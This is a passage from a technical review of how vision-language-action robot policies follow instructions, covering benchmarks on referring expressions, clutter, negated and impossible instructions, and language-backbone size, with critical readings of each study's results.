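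As the success rate falls, the main error can change from failing to grasp the named object to failing to reach it. In another test with SmolVLA and five simulated objects, Emukpere and colleagues kept each object mostly within its own region of the table. With regions of 4 by 6 cm, the policy grasped the named object in 90 of 100 trials. With regions of 8 by 12 cm, it succeeded in 37, but the gripper ended within 5 cm of the named object in 93, so most failures were failed grasps. When the objects could be anywhere, it succeeded in 2 trials and ended near the named object in 4. Raising the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 made no meaningful difference in this last condition.

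### Spa-Bench

In *Spa-Bench*, Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias (2026) tested referring expressions on a real SO-101 arm. They recorded 1,200 demonstrations, 200 for each of six tasks, and fine-tuned five policies on them. Two did too badly on the familiar tasks to be worth testing further. The other three (π0.5, MolmoAct2 and a GR00T N1.7 with a frozen language model) each completed 900 trials.

The Object State task extends the carrot-and-banana grid to four kinds of object and four states (open, closed, upright and upside-down). Training leaves out one state for each object. The policies learn "upside-down" from a striped cup, a brown cup and a spice container. They also learn to pick up an upside-down white cup, but only with the instruction "Move a white cup into the bowl", so no training instruction describes a white cup as upside-down. In the test, an upright and an upside-down white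 cup stand on the table, and the robot has to take the upside-down one.

The table gives the range of success rates (%) across the three policies. Each policy had 20 trials per task on familiar pairings and 50 on new ones. The last column comes from 20 of the new-pairing scenes, with an instruction that does not use the description.

| Task | Example | Familiar pairings | New pairings | Direct instruction |
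|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object State | "Place the closed white cup in the bowl" | 80–90 | 34–76 | 90–100 |
| Relative Size | "Place the smallest object in the bowl" | 85–95 | 54–64 | 95–100 |
| Referential Description | "Place the pencil sharpener furthest from the yellow pen in the bowl" | 60–80 | 36–68 | 60–85 |
| Relational Placement | "Place the green pen to the left of the red block" | 65–80 | 50–78 | 85–90 |
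| Ordinal Position | "Place the third object from the left in the bowl" | 35–50 | 42–54 | 85–100 |
| Counting | "Leave exactly two objects in the bowl" | 55–60 | 0 | 55–80 |
| All tasks | | 67.5–73.3 | 40.7–52.0 | 81.7–89.2 |

The drop on new pairings varied widely between tasks. In Ordinal Position, new pairings were no harder than familiar ones, because the policies did badly on both. The rows had two to four objects, so picking at random would succeed 25% to 50% of the time. In 74 of the 79 failures on new pairings, the arm reached for the wrong object.

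In Object State, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 36% and 34% of trials with new pairings, below the 50% expected from choosing between two cups at random. Across the three policies, 75 of the 77 failures involved the right kind of object in the wrong state. Whenever a training instruction mentioned the state of a white cup, the target was a cup that was not upside-down, so the policies may have learned to prefer such cups whenever an instruction combines "white cup" with a state.

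All three policies failed every new-pairing trial in Counting, and in 148 of the 150 trials the arm never started the task. These failures may be weaker evidence about counting than they seem. Both withheld cases start with two objects in the bowl, and the task is to end with one or three. If every counting demonstration moved a single object, as these cases do, then two objects in the bowl always meant that the task was finished. A policy that learned to stop when it saw two objects there would not move in any of these trials.

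The policies behaved similarly in Relational Placement. When the two objects were already close together but in the wrong arrangement, the policies corrected them in only one to three of 20 trials.

Excluding Counting shrinks the drop from familiar to new pairings from 21–28 percentage points to 14–22. The policies also did 9–17 points worse on familiar descriptions when the objects came from another task, though the scenes in that comparison weren't matched.

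### What the direct instructions prove

A direct instruction replaces a description of the target, such as "the crushed soda can closest to the airplane toy", with a name, such as "the crushed Coke can". In the same 120 scenes, the three policies succeeded 41.7–60.8% of the time with descriptions and 81.7–89.2% with direct instructions. The layout and the required movement stayed the same, so a lack of motor skill can't explain the difference.

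But the gap of 28 to 40 points reflects familiarity as well as spatial understanding, because the direct instructions appeared in fine-tuning and the new pairings, by design, did not. Success on familiar pairings was 14 to 16 points lower than with direct instructions. This suggests that a third to a half of the gap comes from having to interpret a description at all and the rest from the new pairing, though the comparison is rough because the scenes differ.

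Unfamiliar wording isn't enough to explain the gap either. When Tien-Smith and colleagues reworded the direct instructions in 60 of these scenes, success was still 70.0–90.0%, compared with 48.3–65.0% for the original descriptions.

In two tasks, the direct instruction is also less specific. "A white cup" fits both cups on the table, and "next to the red block" doesn't specify which side. Ordinal Position is a cleaner comparison, because the object's name and its place in the row each identify a single target. The policies could clearly pick up these objects, and usually did when the instruction named them.

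### Separating a wrong choice from a missing skill

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) separates reasoning failures from motor failures in another way. Its simulated benchmark, BeTTER, changes the layout or the instruction but uses only objects and positions from training. This precaution, called kinematic isolation, makes it unlikely that a wrong reach comes from an unfamiliar movement. It is a weaker check than giving the policy a direct instruction in the same scene, because it assumes the policy has the motor skill without testing it.

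In one task, the robot has to choose between a red and a blue object, one above the other in the image. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each policy grasped the correct object when the experimenters paired scenes and instructions in new ways.

| Policy | "top" | "bottom" | "red" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65 | 50 | 70 | 35 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Being-H0.5 | 100 | 30 | 95 | 45 |

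A policy that ignored the words would average at most 50% across each pair of instructions. GR00T N1.6 scored 5% on colour instructions, so the words did affect where it went. It used an instruction shortcut. "Red" had accompanied a downward movement in training, and the arm still moved down when the red object was at the top. Being-H0.5 favoured the upper object whatever the instruction.

The benchmark also includes a cluttered desk, where the robot has to throw away rubbish such as crumpled napkins and leave useful things such as a computer mouse. All the test layouts were new, so the policies couldn't rely on remembered positions. The study measures the distractor grasp rate:

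$$\text{DGR} = \frac{\text{grasp attempts at distractors}}{\text{all grasp attempts}}$$

Trials in which the arm stops without making an attempt don't count toward the rate. If eight of a policy's 20 attempts are at the mouse or a mug, its rate is 40%.

The study reports substantial rates of grasping distractors for all three policies and concludes that they grasp blindly at whatever stands out. But the rates need to be compared with chance before they can support that conclusion. If three of five objects were distractors, a policy that chose at random would pick a distractor 60% of the time, and a rate of 40% would mean that the policy could partly tell rubbish from useful things. In a simpler scene, where a red block had replaced the red apple the robot was meant to pack, π0.5 correctly left the block alone in 85% of trials.

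Low image resolution may contribute to errors in choosing between objects. One study tested how well a 2-billion-parameter VLM, trained partly on robot data, could locate described objects in still images. The model's score fell from 29.5 to 7.5 when it received one image of 224 by 224 pixels, a typical input for a robot policy, instead of several detailed patches. The study did not test a robot, so it shows only that the detail needed to tell objects apart can be lost before a policy chooses one.

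### Collisions and hidden targets

Clutter also obstructs the arm. In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) added one to 12 household objects to SimplerEnv tasks. They left enough room to grasp the target and hid at most half of it. The table shows results (%) for the three policies that attempted all the tasks, from a set of 6,000 simulated scenarios.

| Policy | Success without clutter | Success with clutter | Success without touching a distractor | Trials with a collision | Failed to grasp the target |
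|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 71.1 | 47.0 | 9.3 | 84.0 | 28.7 |
| CogACT | 74.3 | 48.0 | 10.2 | 87.2 | 39.5 |
| SpatialVLA | 58.7 | 24.0 | 8.4 | 68.4 | 44.4 |

A trial counts as a success even if the arm knocks things over on the way. About four in five of π0's successes in clutter involved a collision, which would be a problem with something fragile on the table, such as a glass.

Rasouli and colleagues also report much lower success when distractors partly hid the target. The better evidence for this is their breakdown by degree of occlusion, in which success dropped steeply until about 20% of the target was hidden and then levelled off, although SpatialVLA fell to zero at the highest level. Their main figures, which for π0 are 34.6% without occlusion and 12.4% with it, don't establish the effect. These add up to the overall 47.0%, so they must be shares of all trials and depend on how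 many trials had occlusion.

Policies also often chose the wrong object. One arm took a blue tin of spam instead of a green can of 7UP. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) examined this error in simulated homes, using policies that had not been trained in those scenes. Success fell by more than half when five or more distractors stood near the target, and in a sample of 200 scenes, almost the entire drop came from policies going for the wrong object. *TAG* (2026) likewise traces many errors in clutter to plausible grasps that land on the wrong object or slightly off the target.

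Rasouli and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on 42 demonstrations per skill, all without distractors. On a real UR5e arm, the policy sometimes confused its target with a single distractor. Adding 45 cluttered demonstrations per skill raised success from 47% to 65% and cut collisions from 38% to 27%. The extra data also doubled the training set, and there was no control that added 45 clean demonstrations instead, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the clutter.

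### Why added objects sometimes do little harm

In LIBERO, by contrast, Fei and colleagues found that adding objects to the scene barely lowered success for five of their policies, including π0 and π0-FAST, while moving the target lowered it a lot. The drop after moving the target suggests that the policies rely on a memorised position, though Fei and colleagues first took the result with added objects as a sign that the policies focus on the right object. In the test with added objects, the target stayed where it had been in training, so an arm going to a memorised place would still find it.

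In the scenes in *Distracted Robot* and BeTTER's desk task, the policy can rely less on memory and has to find the target by sight, so similar objects can distract it. A policy can therefore seem robust to distractors because it relies on memory and isn't looking for the target.

The kind of distractor also matters. *LENS* (2026) added extra copies of the goal object, a bowl, to LIBERO-Spatial scenes, and π0.5's success rate fell from 85% to 50%. An extra bowl is much easier to mistake for the target than an unrelated object is. Adding the same distractors with the target in its original position and in a new one would show how much of the apparent robustness comes from memorizing that position.

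### Locating the object before acting

If a policy can move objects but often chooses the wrong one, another model could make the choice. Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025), in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, built such a system, OBEYED-VLA, for a real UR10e arm. It works in five steps:

1. A segmentation model outlines every object in the images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera.
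2. A VLM lists the objects that the instruction requires. It then receives the fixed camera's image with a number on each outline, and returns the numbers of those objects. This step runs once, at the start of the trial.
3. The VLM finds the same objects in the wrist camera's image, using cut-outs from the fixed camera as references.
4. The system blanks out everything else and converts what remains into estimated depth, which keeps the objects' shape but removes their colour and texture.
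5. π0 or π0-FAST receives these images with the instruction and produces the movements.

Each of the 2,000 demonstrations showed a single object beside a bin. With 0, 1, 4 and 7 distractors, the π0 version with a locating step succeeded in 93.8%, 92.7%, 85.0% and 79.2% of trials. Ordinary π0, fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, succeeded in only 5% of trials with four distractors, below the 20% expected from picking one of the five objects at random. Because each scene in the demonstrations had only one object, the policy could fit them without using the instruction. The comparison therefore shows what a locating step can add to a policy fine-tuned without clutter, and a policy fine-tuned in clutter would have been a stronger baseline.

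Blanking out the other objects accounts for most of the gain. Even a simpler version, which searched each camera image separately and kept the colours, reached 71% with four distractors. Matching objects between the cameras mattered most for instructions such as "place the left object in the bin" when three objects were in a row. Success was 73% with matching, 43% without it and 20% for ordinary π0. Depth helped mainly with objects absent from training, where it raised success from 70% to 78%.

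With the extra models, one cycle takes 0.78 seconds, of which π0 accounts for 0.15. Vo and colleagues cut the average trial to 29.8 seconds, compared with 26.5 for π0 alone, by calling the VLM only when the objects in view changed and estimating depth in parallel.

A front end like this can resolve the referring expression without any help from the policy. In *Augmented Reality for RObots (ARRO)*, Mirjalili, Jülg and colleagues (2025) used one with a policy that receives only images, not instructions. A VLM identified, for instance, the blue cube farther from the yellow one, and the system hid everything except that cube and the gripper. The real arm reliably pushed the correct cube. Without the front end, the same kind of policy often chose the wrong cube, but it had no way of knowing which one to push, so its failure isn't evidence of how well policies understand relations.

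The robot's choice is then only as good as the locating model's. In one OBEYED-VLA trial, a mayonnaise bottle partly hid the mustard, the system treated the two as one object, and the gripper hit the mustard. Vo and colleagues saw such errors less often than failed grasps. *LENS*, which also removes irrelevant objects from the image, raised π0.5's success with the extra bowls from 50% to 69%. However, its simulated tests used the simulator's own object outlines because ordinary detectors were unreliable there. In the simulated homes, a modular planner that used a VLM succeeded nearly twice as often as the best policy Guru and colleagues tested, but it too got much worse as clutter increased.

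Hiding distractors from the policy also hides obstacles the arm needs to avoid. If the policy's input shows only the mustard and the bin, the arm can't steer around a bottle between them. A front end that corrects the choice of object could therefore leave the collisions in *Distracted Robot* unchanged or make them more frequent.

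## Prohibitions, exclusions and instructions that cannot be carried out

People often tell a robot what not to do, and sometimes ask for something it can't do at all. Such instructions call for different behaviour:

| Case | Example | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | "Bring me any tool except the knife" | Choose another object |
| Forbidden place or manner | "Pick up the mug, but don't touch the handle" | Do the task while keeping away from a region or avoiding a way of moving |
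| Limit on a permitted task | "Put the meat and vegetables on plates, but don't mix them" | Do the task without causing one particular outcome |
| Absent object or false premise | "Give me the rubber duck", when there is no duck | Hold still, and ideally explain why |

Nouns in robot training data nearly always name something to grasp or a place to put it, and negation is rare. A policy that matches nouns to trained tasks will therefore treat "not the knife" as a request for the knife, and will do worse than a policy that picks a tool at random.

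Success has to include both the task and the constraint. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, accept a path τ under a negated instruction ℓ only if

$$G(\tau, \ell) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad C(\tau, \ell) = 1$$

where *G* is 1 if the robot completes the task and *C* is 1 if it respects the constraint. Either condition is easy to meet alone. A robot that never moves respects every prohibition, and one that hands over the knife has still brought a tool.

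### NegaBench

Li and colleagues built NegaBench, a benchmark for a simulated two-armed robot. Its ten scenarios are divided equally among five categories: excluding an object, an attribute ("the drink that is not red"), a comparison ("the cup but not the nearest one"), a destination, and several of these at once. After fine-tuning on affirmative instructions only, π0.5 succeeded in 92.77% of affirmative trials and 2.60% of negated ones. On five household tasks with a real arm, the figures were 91.6% and 12.4%.

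These rates are lower than a policy would achieve by ignoring the prohibition. In one simulated scene, some trials ruled out the biggest dumbbell, which was red, and others ruled out the smallest, which was black. A policy with a fixed preference for either dumbbell would have succeeded about half the time, but π0.5 never succeeded. It could pick up either dumbbell on request, so mentioning a dumbbell in the prohibition probably led it to choose that one.

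The benchmark's design also contributes to the low score. Each forbidden action is a task in the training data, often with a nearly identical instruction. "Pick the cup that is not full" differs by one word from "pick the cup that is full", so the closest training instruction is for the forbidden action.

### Learning negation from affirmative demonstrations

NegaAlign, the remedy Li and colleagues propose, needs no demonstrations of negated instructions. They wrote the negated instructions by hand and linked each one to affirmative instructions in the existing data. For "place any food except the chips on the plate", the acceptable instructions are to place the fries or the hamburger, and the excluded one is to place the chips. Training then repeats three steps:

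1. Choose an acceptable instruction, such as the one about the fries, and take an image from a demonstration of it.
2. Run the original backbone on that image with the fries instruction and again with the chips instruction. The image tokens that differ most between the two runs show where the choice of object matters.
3. Run the backbone with extra layers on the same image and the negated instruction. Adjust only the extra layers, so that those image tokens become more like the ones from the fries run.

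The recorded movements play no part in this training, and the action expert doesn't run.

In π0.5, the extra layers sit before eight of the backbone's own layers and change only the instruction's tokens. Each one compresses the instruction into a code for its content and a code for whether it is negated. From the content code, it predicts the content of an acceptable affirmative instruction and shifts each token *h* accordingly:

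$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t + g\, \Delta h_t$$

Here Δ*h* is the shift, and *g* is a number between 0 and 1 computed from the negation code. Training pushes *g* towards 1 for negated instructions and towards 0 for affirmative ones, so that affirmative instructions pass through almost unchanged.

Without aligning the image tokens, success on negated instructions was 21.35%. With the alignment but no gate *g*, it was 86.65%, while success on affirmative instructions fell to 40.52%. The importance of the image tokens is consistent with the masking experiments by Zhang and colleagues. When Li and colleagues stopped the image tokens in π0.5 from attending to the instruction, the predicted movements for acceptable and excluded instructions became almost identical.

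### Negated demonstrations and rewritten commands

The table compares NegaAlign with two alternatives in simulation. Each cell gives the success rate (%) on affirmative instructions, then on negated ones.

| Method | π0.5 | π0 | GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative demonstrations only | 92.77 / 2.60 | 68.20 / 15.40 | 71.09 / 1.05 |
| Affirmative and negated demonstrations | 91.41 / 88.60 | 71.68 / 71.25 | 75.46 / 68.85 |
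| NegaAlign | 92.51 / 88.45 | 68.41 / 63.30 | 72.89 / 57.75 |
| A VLM rewrites the command | 71.58 / 55.70 | – | – |

On π0.5, NegaAlign performs as well as training with 800 additional negated demonstrations, and takes 4.6 hours instead of 179.9. It scores 8 points lower than that training on π0 and 11 points lower on GR00T.

The saving in demonstrations is less impressive than it sounds, because ordinary fine-tuning would not need new ones either. A demonstration of "pick up the drink that is not red" shows the arm picking up the green drink, and the affirmative data already contains recordings of that. The negated sentence could be attached to those recordings for fine-tuning, but this option was not included in the comparison.

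In the rewriting baseline, a 2-billion-parameter VLM rephrased instructions as affirmative commands before π0.5 received them. This worked about as well as NegaAlign for attributes (94.0% success versus 94.5%), but much worse in the other categories. The VLM shortened "place any food except the chips on the plate" to "place any food on the plate", and returned one of the dumbbell instructions unchanged. It also rewrote commands that were already affirmative, which lowered success on them by 21 points.

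Li and colleagues conclude that direct rewriting is not an effective solution in this setting. Their conclusion may hold only for the rewriter they tested. A fairer test would use a larger VLM, leave affirmative commands unchanged and give the VLM a list of commands the policy can follow.

APT, the training method meant to protect the backbone's language abilities, reached only 8.20% on negated instructions after affirmative training.

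### New prohibitions

The tests used the same negated sentences as NegaAlign's training, 13 in simulation and five on the real robot. A lookup table could replace each sentence with its acceptable affirmative counterpart and pass that to the original π0.5. This setup would probably score close to the policy's 93% on affirmative instructions without interpreting negation. Li and colleagues describe their goal as adapting a policy to a given set of negated instructions. The results support that, but they don't show that the policy would obey a new prohibition.

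On the real arm, NegaAlign raised success on negated instructions from 31 to 222 of 250 trials (88.8%). The robot still handed over the knife in 21 of 25 trials when asked for it, so it had not just learned to avoid knives. But each real scene had only one negated instruction, so a policy that had learned to hand over the spoon whenever the sentence contained "not" would also have passed. Asking for a piece of tableware "but not the spoon" would expose this shortcut.

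In simulation, π0.5 almost always followed opposite prohibitions in the same scene, so it must have used more of each sentence there than the word "not".

A combined success rate also doesn't show how often the robot did what it was told not to do. With NegaAlign, the real robot failed in 13 of 50 trials when told to hand over tableware but not the knife. It succeeded in 23 of 25 trials when asked directly for the spoon, so physical errors would explain only about four of the 13 failures. In the others, it may well have reached for the knife. For prohibitions like this one, the violation rate matters more than the success rate.

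### Forbidden regions

To obey "don't touch the handle", a robot has to know where the handle is and keep its fingers away from it. In *Potential-Guided Particle Steering for Negation-Constrained Dexterous Grasping*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2026) tested whether models that place a simulated multi-fingered hand on an object follow such instructions. Their benchmark, NegGrasp, has 2,793 test instructions. DextER, an existing model, touched the forbidden part in 57.9% of cases.

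One proposed explanation is that DextER mistakes the forbidden part for a second target, because every part named in its training was one to touch. This is plausible, but a model that ignored the prohibition would also violate it often. Comparing how often DextER touches the part with and without the prohibition, with nothing else changed, would help distinguish the two explanations.

Their method, PGPS, leaves the prohibition out of the instruction that the grasp generator receives. A language model splits the request into a part to grasp and a part to avoid, and another model finds the forbidden part on the object's 3D shape. The generator then refines 16 candidate grasps from noise. When a candidate's predicted contact points come within 5 cm of the forbidden part, PGPS changes their direction of movement from *v_A* to

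$$v = v_A + w\, g_\perp$$

where *v_A* is the direction for grasping the permitted part and *w* is 4. To find *g*⊥, PGPS subtracts the direction for grasping the forbidden part from *v_A* and keeps only the component at right angles to *v_A*. This pushes the contacts sideways without cancelling the movement towards the permitted part. At two points in the process, PGPS also drops candidates heading for the forbidden part and copies better ones. A geometric check then selects the final grasp.

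Violations fell to 17.2%. Grasps touched the right part and avoided the forbidden one 61.5% of the time, compared with 34.1% for DextER. But splitting the request and choosing among 16 candidates had already cut violations to 29.9% with DextER and 19.6% with the new generator, so steering contributed only the last 2.4 percentage points. Only 38.7% of the final grasps both held the object stably and avoided the forbidden part. The tests covered one forbidden region at a time and did not use a physical robot.

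Other systems also enforce constraints outside the policy. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), a controller performs a simulated task without accounting for the constraint, while a separate filter enforces instructions such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". For mobile robots, *From Words to Safety* (2025) distinguishes places the robot must avoid from limits on how it moves, such as slowing down near a sofa. Prohibitions enforced this way don't have to appear in the controller's training data, but the robot depends on another model to locate what it must avoid.

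The user may not mention the danger. Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026) use a VLM to infer it from the task and the scene in *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*. The VLM first rejects the task if it judges that the task could cause irreversible harm. Otherwise, it identifies pairs of objects that must not come into certain positions relative to each other, and an obstacle-avoidance module steers the arm around the resulting regions. They tested the system in simulation and on a real robot.

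### Requests that can't be carried out

Some requests call for no movement, but demonstrations don't teach a policy to decline. Some developers also delete the parts of demonstrations where the robot doesn't move.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, tested six policies in simulated LIBERO-Goal scenes. With a blank instruction, all six started moving in every one of 200 trials, and five completed some task in 30.5% to 94.0% of trials. Two GR00T models also received impossible instructions such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". Both moved in every trial, and they completed an unrequested task in 61% and 73% of trials. One of the two was also asked for absent objects, and it completed some task in 63.5% of those trials.

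Jang and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Adding "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction stopped none of the policies. It also lowered SmolVLA's success on ordinary instructions from 75.5% to 1.0%.
- A gate compared the policy's first action chunk with the chunk for a blank instruction, and kept the arm still if they were nearly the same. This worked for blank and meaningless instructions on five policies, but with π0.5 it also blocked 22% of valid instructions. An impossible request that changed the predicted movement would pass the gate.
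- Fine-tuning GR00T to hold still when the instruction was blank, vague or random stopped it from completing tasks on such inputs, although the arm often drifted. With requests for absent objects, the policy still completed some task in 66–70% of trials.

The fine-tuned policies had apparently learned what a meaningless instruction looks like, but not to check whether a normal-looking one was possible.

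### Training a policy to refuse

In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) introduced Instruct-Verify-and-Act (IVA), which includes impossible requests in training. They started from LLARVA, a VLA that can also answer in words, and used 800 simulated episodes for each of nine tasks. In about 65% of the episodes, a tenth of the steps came with a request for a plausible but absent object. In the jar scene, for example, the correct response to "close the blue safe" is to say that there is no safe and ask whether the user means the jar. About 20% of the episodes contained absurd requests, such as "open the top elephant", which the model should refuse.

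IVA detected 100% of the plausible false requests in the test. The paper gives 97.78% for the absurd ones, but that is the average for both kinds together. Its results for individual tasks average 95.6% for absurd requests. LLARVA without this training had never seen a refusal, and it detected none. Hsieh and colleagues' abstract on the ACL Anthology page gives a gain in detection of 58.89%, much smaller than in the paper's results.

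The training did not measurably reduce performance on ordinary tasks. IVA succeeded in 42.67% of them and LLARVA in 38.67%, a difference well within the margin of error. IVA's overall score is less informative because it averages refusals with completed tasks. For example, IVA scores 50% on the jar task, although it never closed a jar.

IVA could have reached its high detection rates without checking whether the requested object is there. The tasks differ in their objects, so the model could have learned which nouns belong in which scene. Removing the jar from the jar scene and then asking for it would be a harder test. All the results come from simulation, and Hsieh and colleagues don't report separately how often IVA refused a valid request.

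Another option is to have a separate model screen instructions before the policy acts. *RationalVLA* (2025) trains a VLM to output a reject signal for defective instructions before they reach the low-level policy. But an ordinary VLM does this poorly without further help. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested six VLMs on 6,069 instructions about real robot images, where every instruction called for a refusal or a question. Each model declined between 9.2% and 39.0% of them. On average, the models declined 41.3% of requests for missing objects, but only 2.6% of ambiguous requests, such as "move the wooden block" when there were several blocks.

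Explicit rules and examples in the prompt raised the rate to 93.6% for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model for planning robot tasks, and 88.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini. However, the benchmark contains no valid requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. A motionless arm also doesn't prove that a policy has recognised an impossible request, since the policies in Spa-Bench's counting task failed to start on feasible requests.

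Refusing too readily is a particular risk when the robot can't see the whole scene. In *VLN-NF* (2026), a simulated robot has to explore a room before it can conclude that an object isn't there. When the researchers simply added a "not found" action to an existing navigation model, the model sometimes gave up too early.

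## Whether larger language models and web data improve instruction following

The developers of VLAs hoped that a robot policy would inherit its VLM's knowledge of words. If it does, instruction following should improve with a larger backbone, with a backbone that does better on general vision-language tests, and with co-training on image-and-text data, which should preserve the backbone's existing knowledge.

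The effects of model size and web data are hard to separate because developers usually change several things at once. *VLA Foundry* (2026), for example, credits its better results to a stronger and larger VLM than its previous one. Most comparisons also report only task success, which can rise because the robot grips objects better, even if it doesn't follow instructions any better.

### Larger backbones

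In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed only the backbone, from 2 billion parameters to 552 billion, and kept the action network, demonstrations and training budget the same. They froze every backbone, so only the action side learned from robot data. The table gives success rates (%) in simulation. The last column averages three LIBERO-PRO tests that change the objects or surroundings but not the request.

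| Backbone | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2B | 98.2 | 90.4 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32B | 99.4 | 93.2 | 22.8 |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 2B | 97.6 | 83.2 | 23.3 |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 8B | 99.0 | 88.6 | 31.3 |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 32B | 98.4 | 95.2 | 31.3 or less |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 552B | 98.6 | 96.8 | 45.1 |

Success on Goal, the suite that requires the instruction, rises with model size in both families. The largest model also needed fewer demonstrations, reaching 87.8% on Goal with 10 per task, while a 2B model reached 85.6% with 50. This is the best evidence that size helps, but it may apply only to frozen backbones. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 both score about 98% on Goal with far smaller backbones that are trained on robot data. The two 2B models also differ by 7 points on Goal, more than Cosmos-Reason2 gains from 2B to 8B, so a backbone's training can matter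 as much as a fourfold increase in size.

The 552B model's lead on LIBERO-PRO is harder to attribute to size, because the model comes from a different family, with different training data and architecture. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the larger model did worse. On a real two-armed robot, the 552B policy plugged in a charger in 9 of 10 trials, compared with 4 for a 2B policy, but the improvement was mainly in aligning the plug, which has little to do with language.

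*VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned nine VLMs into policies with the same recipe, which updates all of the backbone's weights, and tested them only in simulation. In the CALVIN benchmark, the robot attempts five tasks in a row, and the score is the average number it completes. The other two columns are success rates (%).

| Backbone | CALVIN | SimplerEnv | LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|---|---|
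| Qwen3-VL, 2B | 4.14 | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, 4B | 3.94 | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 4.04 | 58.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-VL, 30B | 4.08 | 44.8 | 46.8 |
| PaliGemma, 3B | 3.51 | 55.3 | 44.2 |
| KosMos-2, 1.7B | 3.10 | 60.4 | 55.0 |

Language model size has no consistent effect on performance. The smallest Qwen3-VL model scored highest in its family on CALVIN and LIBERO-Long. Each SimplerEnv score comes from 96 trials and is the best of several checkpoints, so chance could explain ten-point gaps between SimplerEnv scores. Size also didn't predict robustness to reworded instructions on LIBERO-Para, where the 7B OpenVLA-OFT did worse than the smaller π0.5.

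A larger language model may be more useful for supplying a policy's text input than as part of the policy itself. In *VLA Grounder* (2026), a separate language model supplies the text for a frozen π0. On one simulated task, π0 succeeded 6.2% of the time alone, 17.3% with a 4B model from the Qwen3.5 family, and 36.5% with a 9B model from the same family. Using the same family makes this a clean comparison of model size, but it covers only one task.

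### Backbones with better general scores

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also compared each policy's results with its VLM's scores on general question-answering tests. The two were strongly correlated on CALVIN, but not on SimplerEnv or LIBERO-Long. This may mean that a better VLM helps when the policy needs the instruction to identify the task. In CALVIN, the policy has to do one task after another in the same scene, while in LIBERO-Long the scene alone is almost enough to identify the task.

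However, the correlation only weakly supports that idea. It comes from nine models in three families, and exists mostly because all six Qwen models beat the other three. The researchers estimated the Qwen models' general ability with different tests from those they used for the others, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. CALVIN's test scene also has unfamiliar colours, which would favour a model with better vision. *VLANeXt Family* (2026) found that more capable backbones generally gave better policies, but it too measured task success.

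Some pretraining matters. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a 3B Qwen2.5-VL policy that scored 3.86 on CALVIN starting from pretrained weights and 1.38 starting from random weights. This comparison doesn't separate the value of language pretraining from that of vision pretraining, because random weights remove both.

They conclude that vision is the main bottleneck. Freezing the vision encoder lowered the same policy's CALVIN score to 2.86, while freezing the word embeddings left it at 3.85. But word embeddings are only the table that gives each word or piece of a word its initial list of numbers, and the language layers above them kept learning in both cases. Freezing a component also preserves what it learned before. The experiment shows that the vision encoder has to adapt to robot control, but it doesn't measure how much the policy relies on language.

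### Removing most of the language layers

If a policy needs a powerful language model, removing most of that model should reduce the policy's success rate. In *Drop-Then-Recovery*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed layers from trained policies, then fine-tuned what remained on LIBERO. The table gives success rates (%) in simulation.

| Layers removed | OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | OpenVLA-OFT, four suites | π0.5, Goal | π0.5, four suites |
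|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 95.0 | 93.0 | 91.7 |
| Half the language layers | 97.8 | 98.3 | 93.4 | 93.3 |
| All but two language layers | 95.4 | 95.1 | 90.6 | 91.0 |
| Half the vision layers | 77.2 | 83.9 | 82.0 | 80.8 |

OpenVLA-OFT performed better with half its language layers removed, probably because a smaller network learns faster within a fixed training budget. The full model scored 95.0% in this experiment, below its published 97.1%. With only one of its 18 language layers left, π0.5 still succeeded in 88.2% of Goal trials.

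This result reflects LIBERO as much as the models. Goal requires a policy to tell ten fixed sentences apart, and one or two layers are apparently enough for that. TurboVLA, which according to *MINERVA* (2026) has no large language model in its control pathway, reaches 97.7% on LIBERO with 0.2 billion parameters. Yet when Zhang and colleagues asked TurboVLA for a different object in a familiar scene, it went to the usual one every time. A policy can therefore lose nearly all its capacity for language, or never have any, and still score well on LIBERO. Sun and colleagues also suspect that standard benchmarks don't fully test language grounding.

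The result shows that the models can relearn LIBERO without these layers, but not that the layers would be useless for unfamiliar requests. Testing the reduced policies on paraphrased and counterfactual instructions would better show whether the layers help with such requests.

On a real parcel-sorting arm, π0.5 succeeded about as often with half its language layers (65.0% and 71.7% in two set-ups) as with all of them (63.3% and 75.0%). The robot only had to pick up one package at a time, so the instructions hardly mattered. With two language layers left, success fell from 66.7% to 35% under green light. The "language" layers also process image tokens, so removing them can make a policy's vision less robust.

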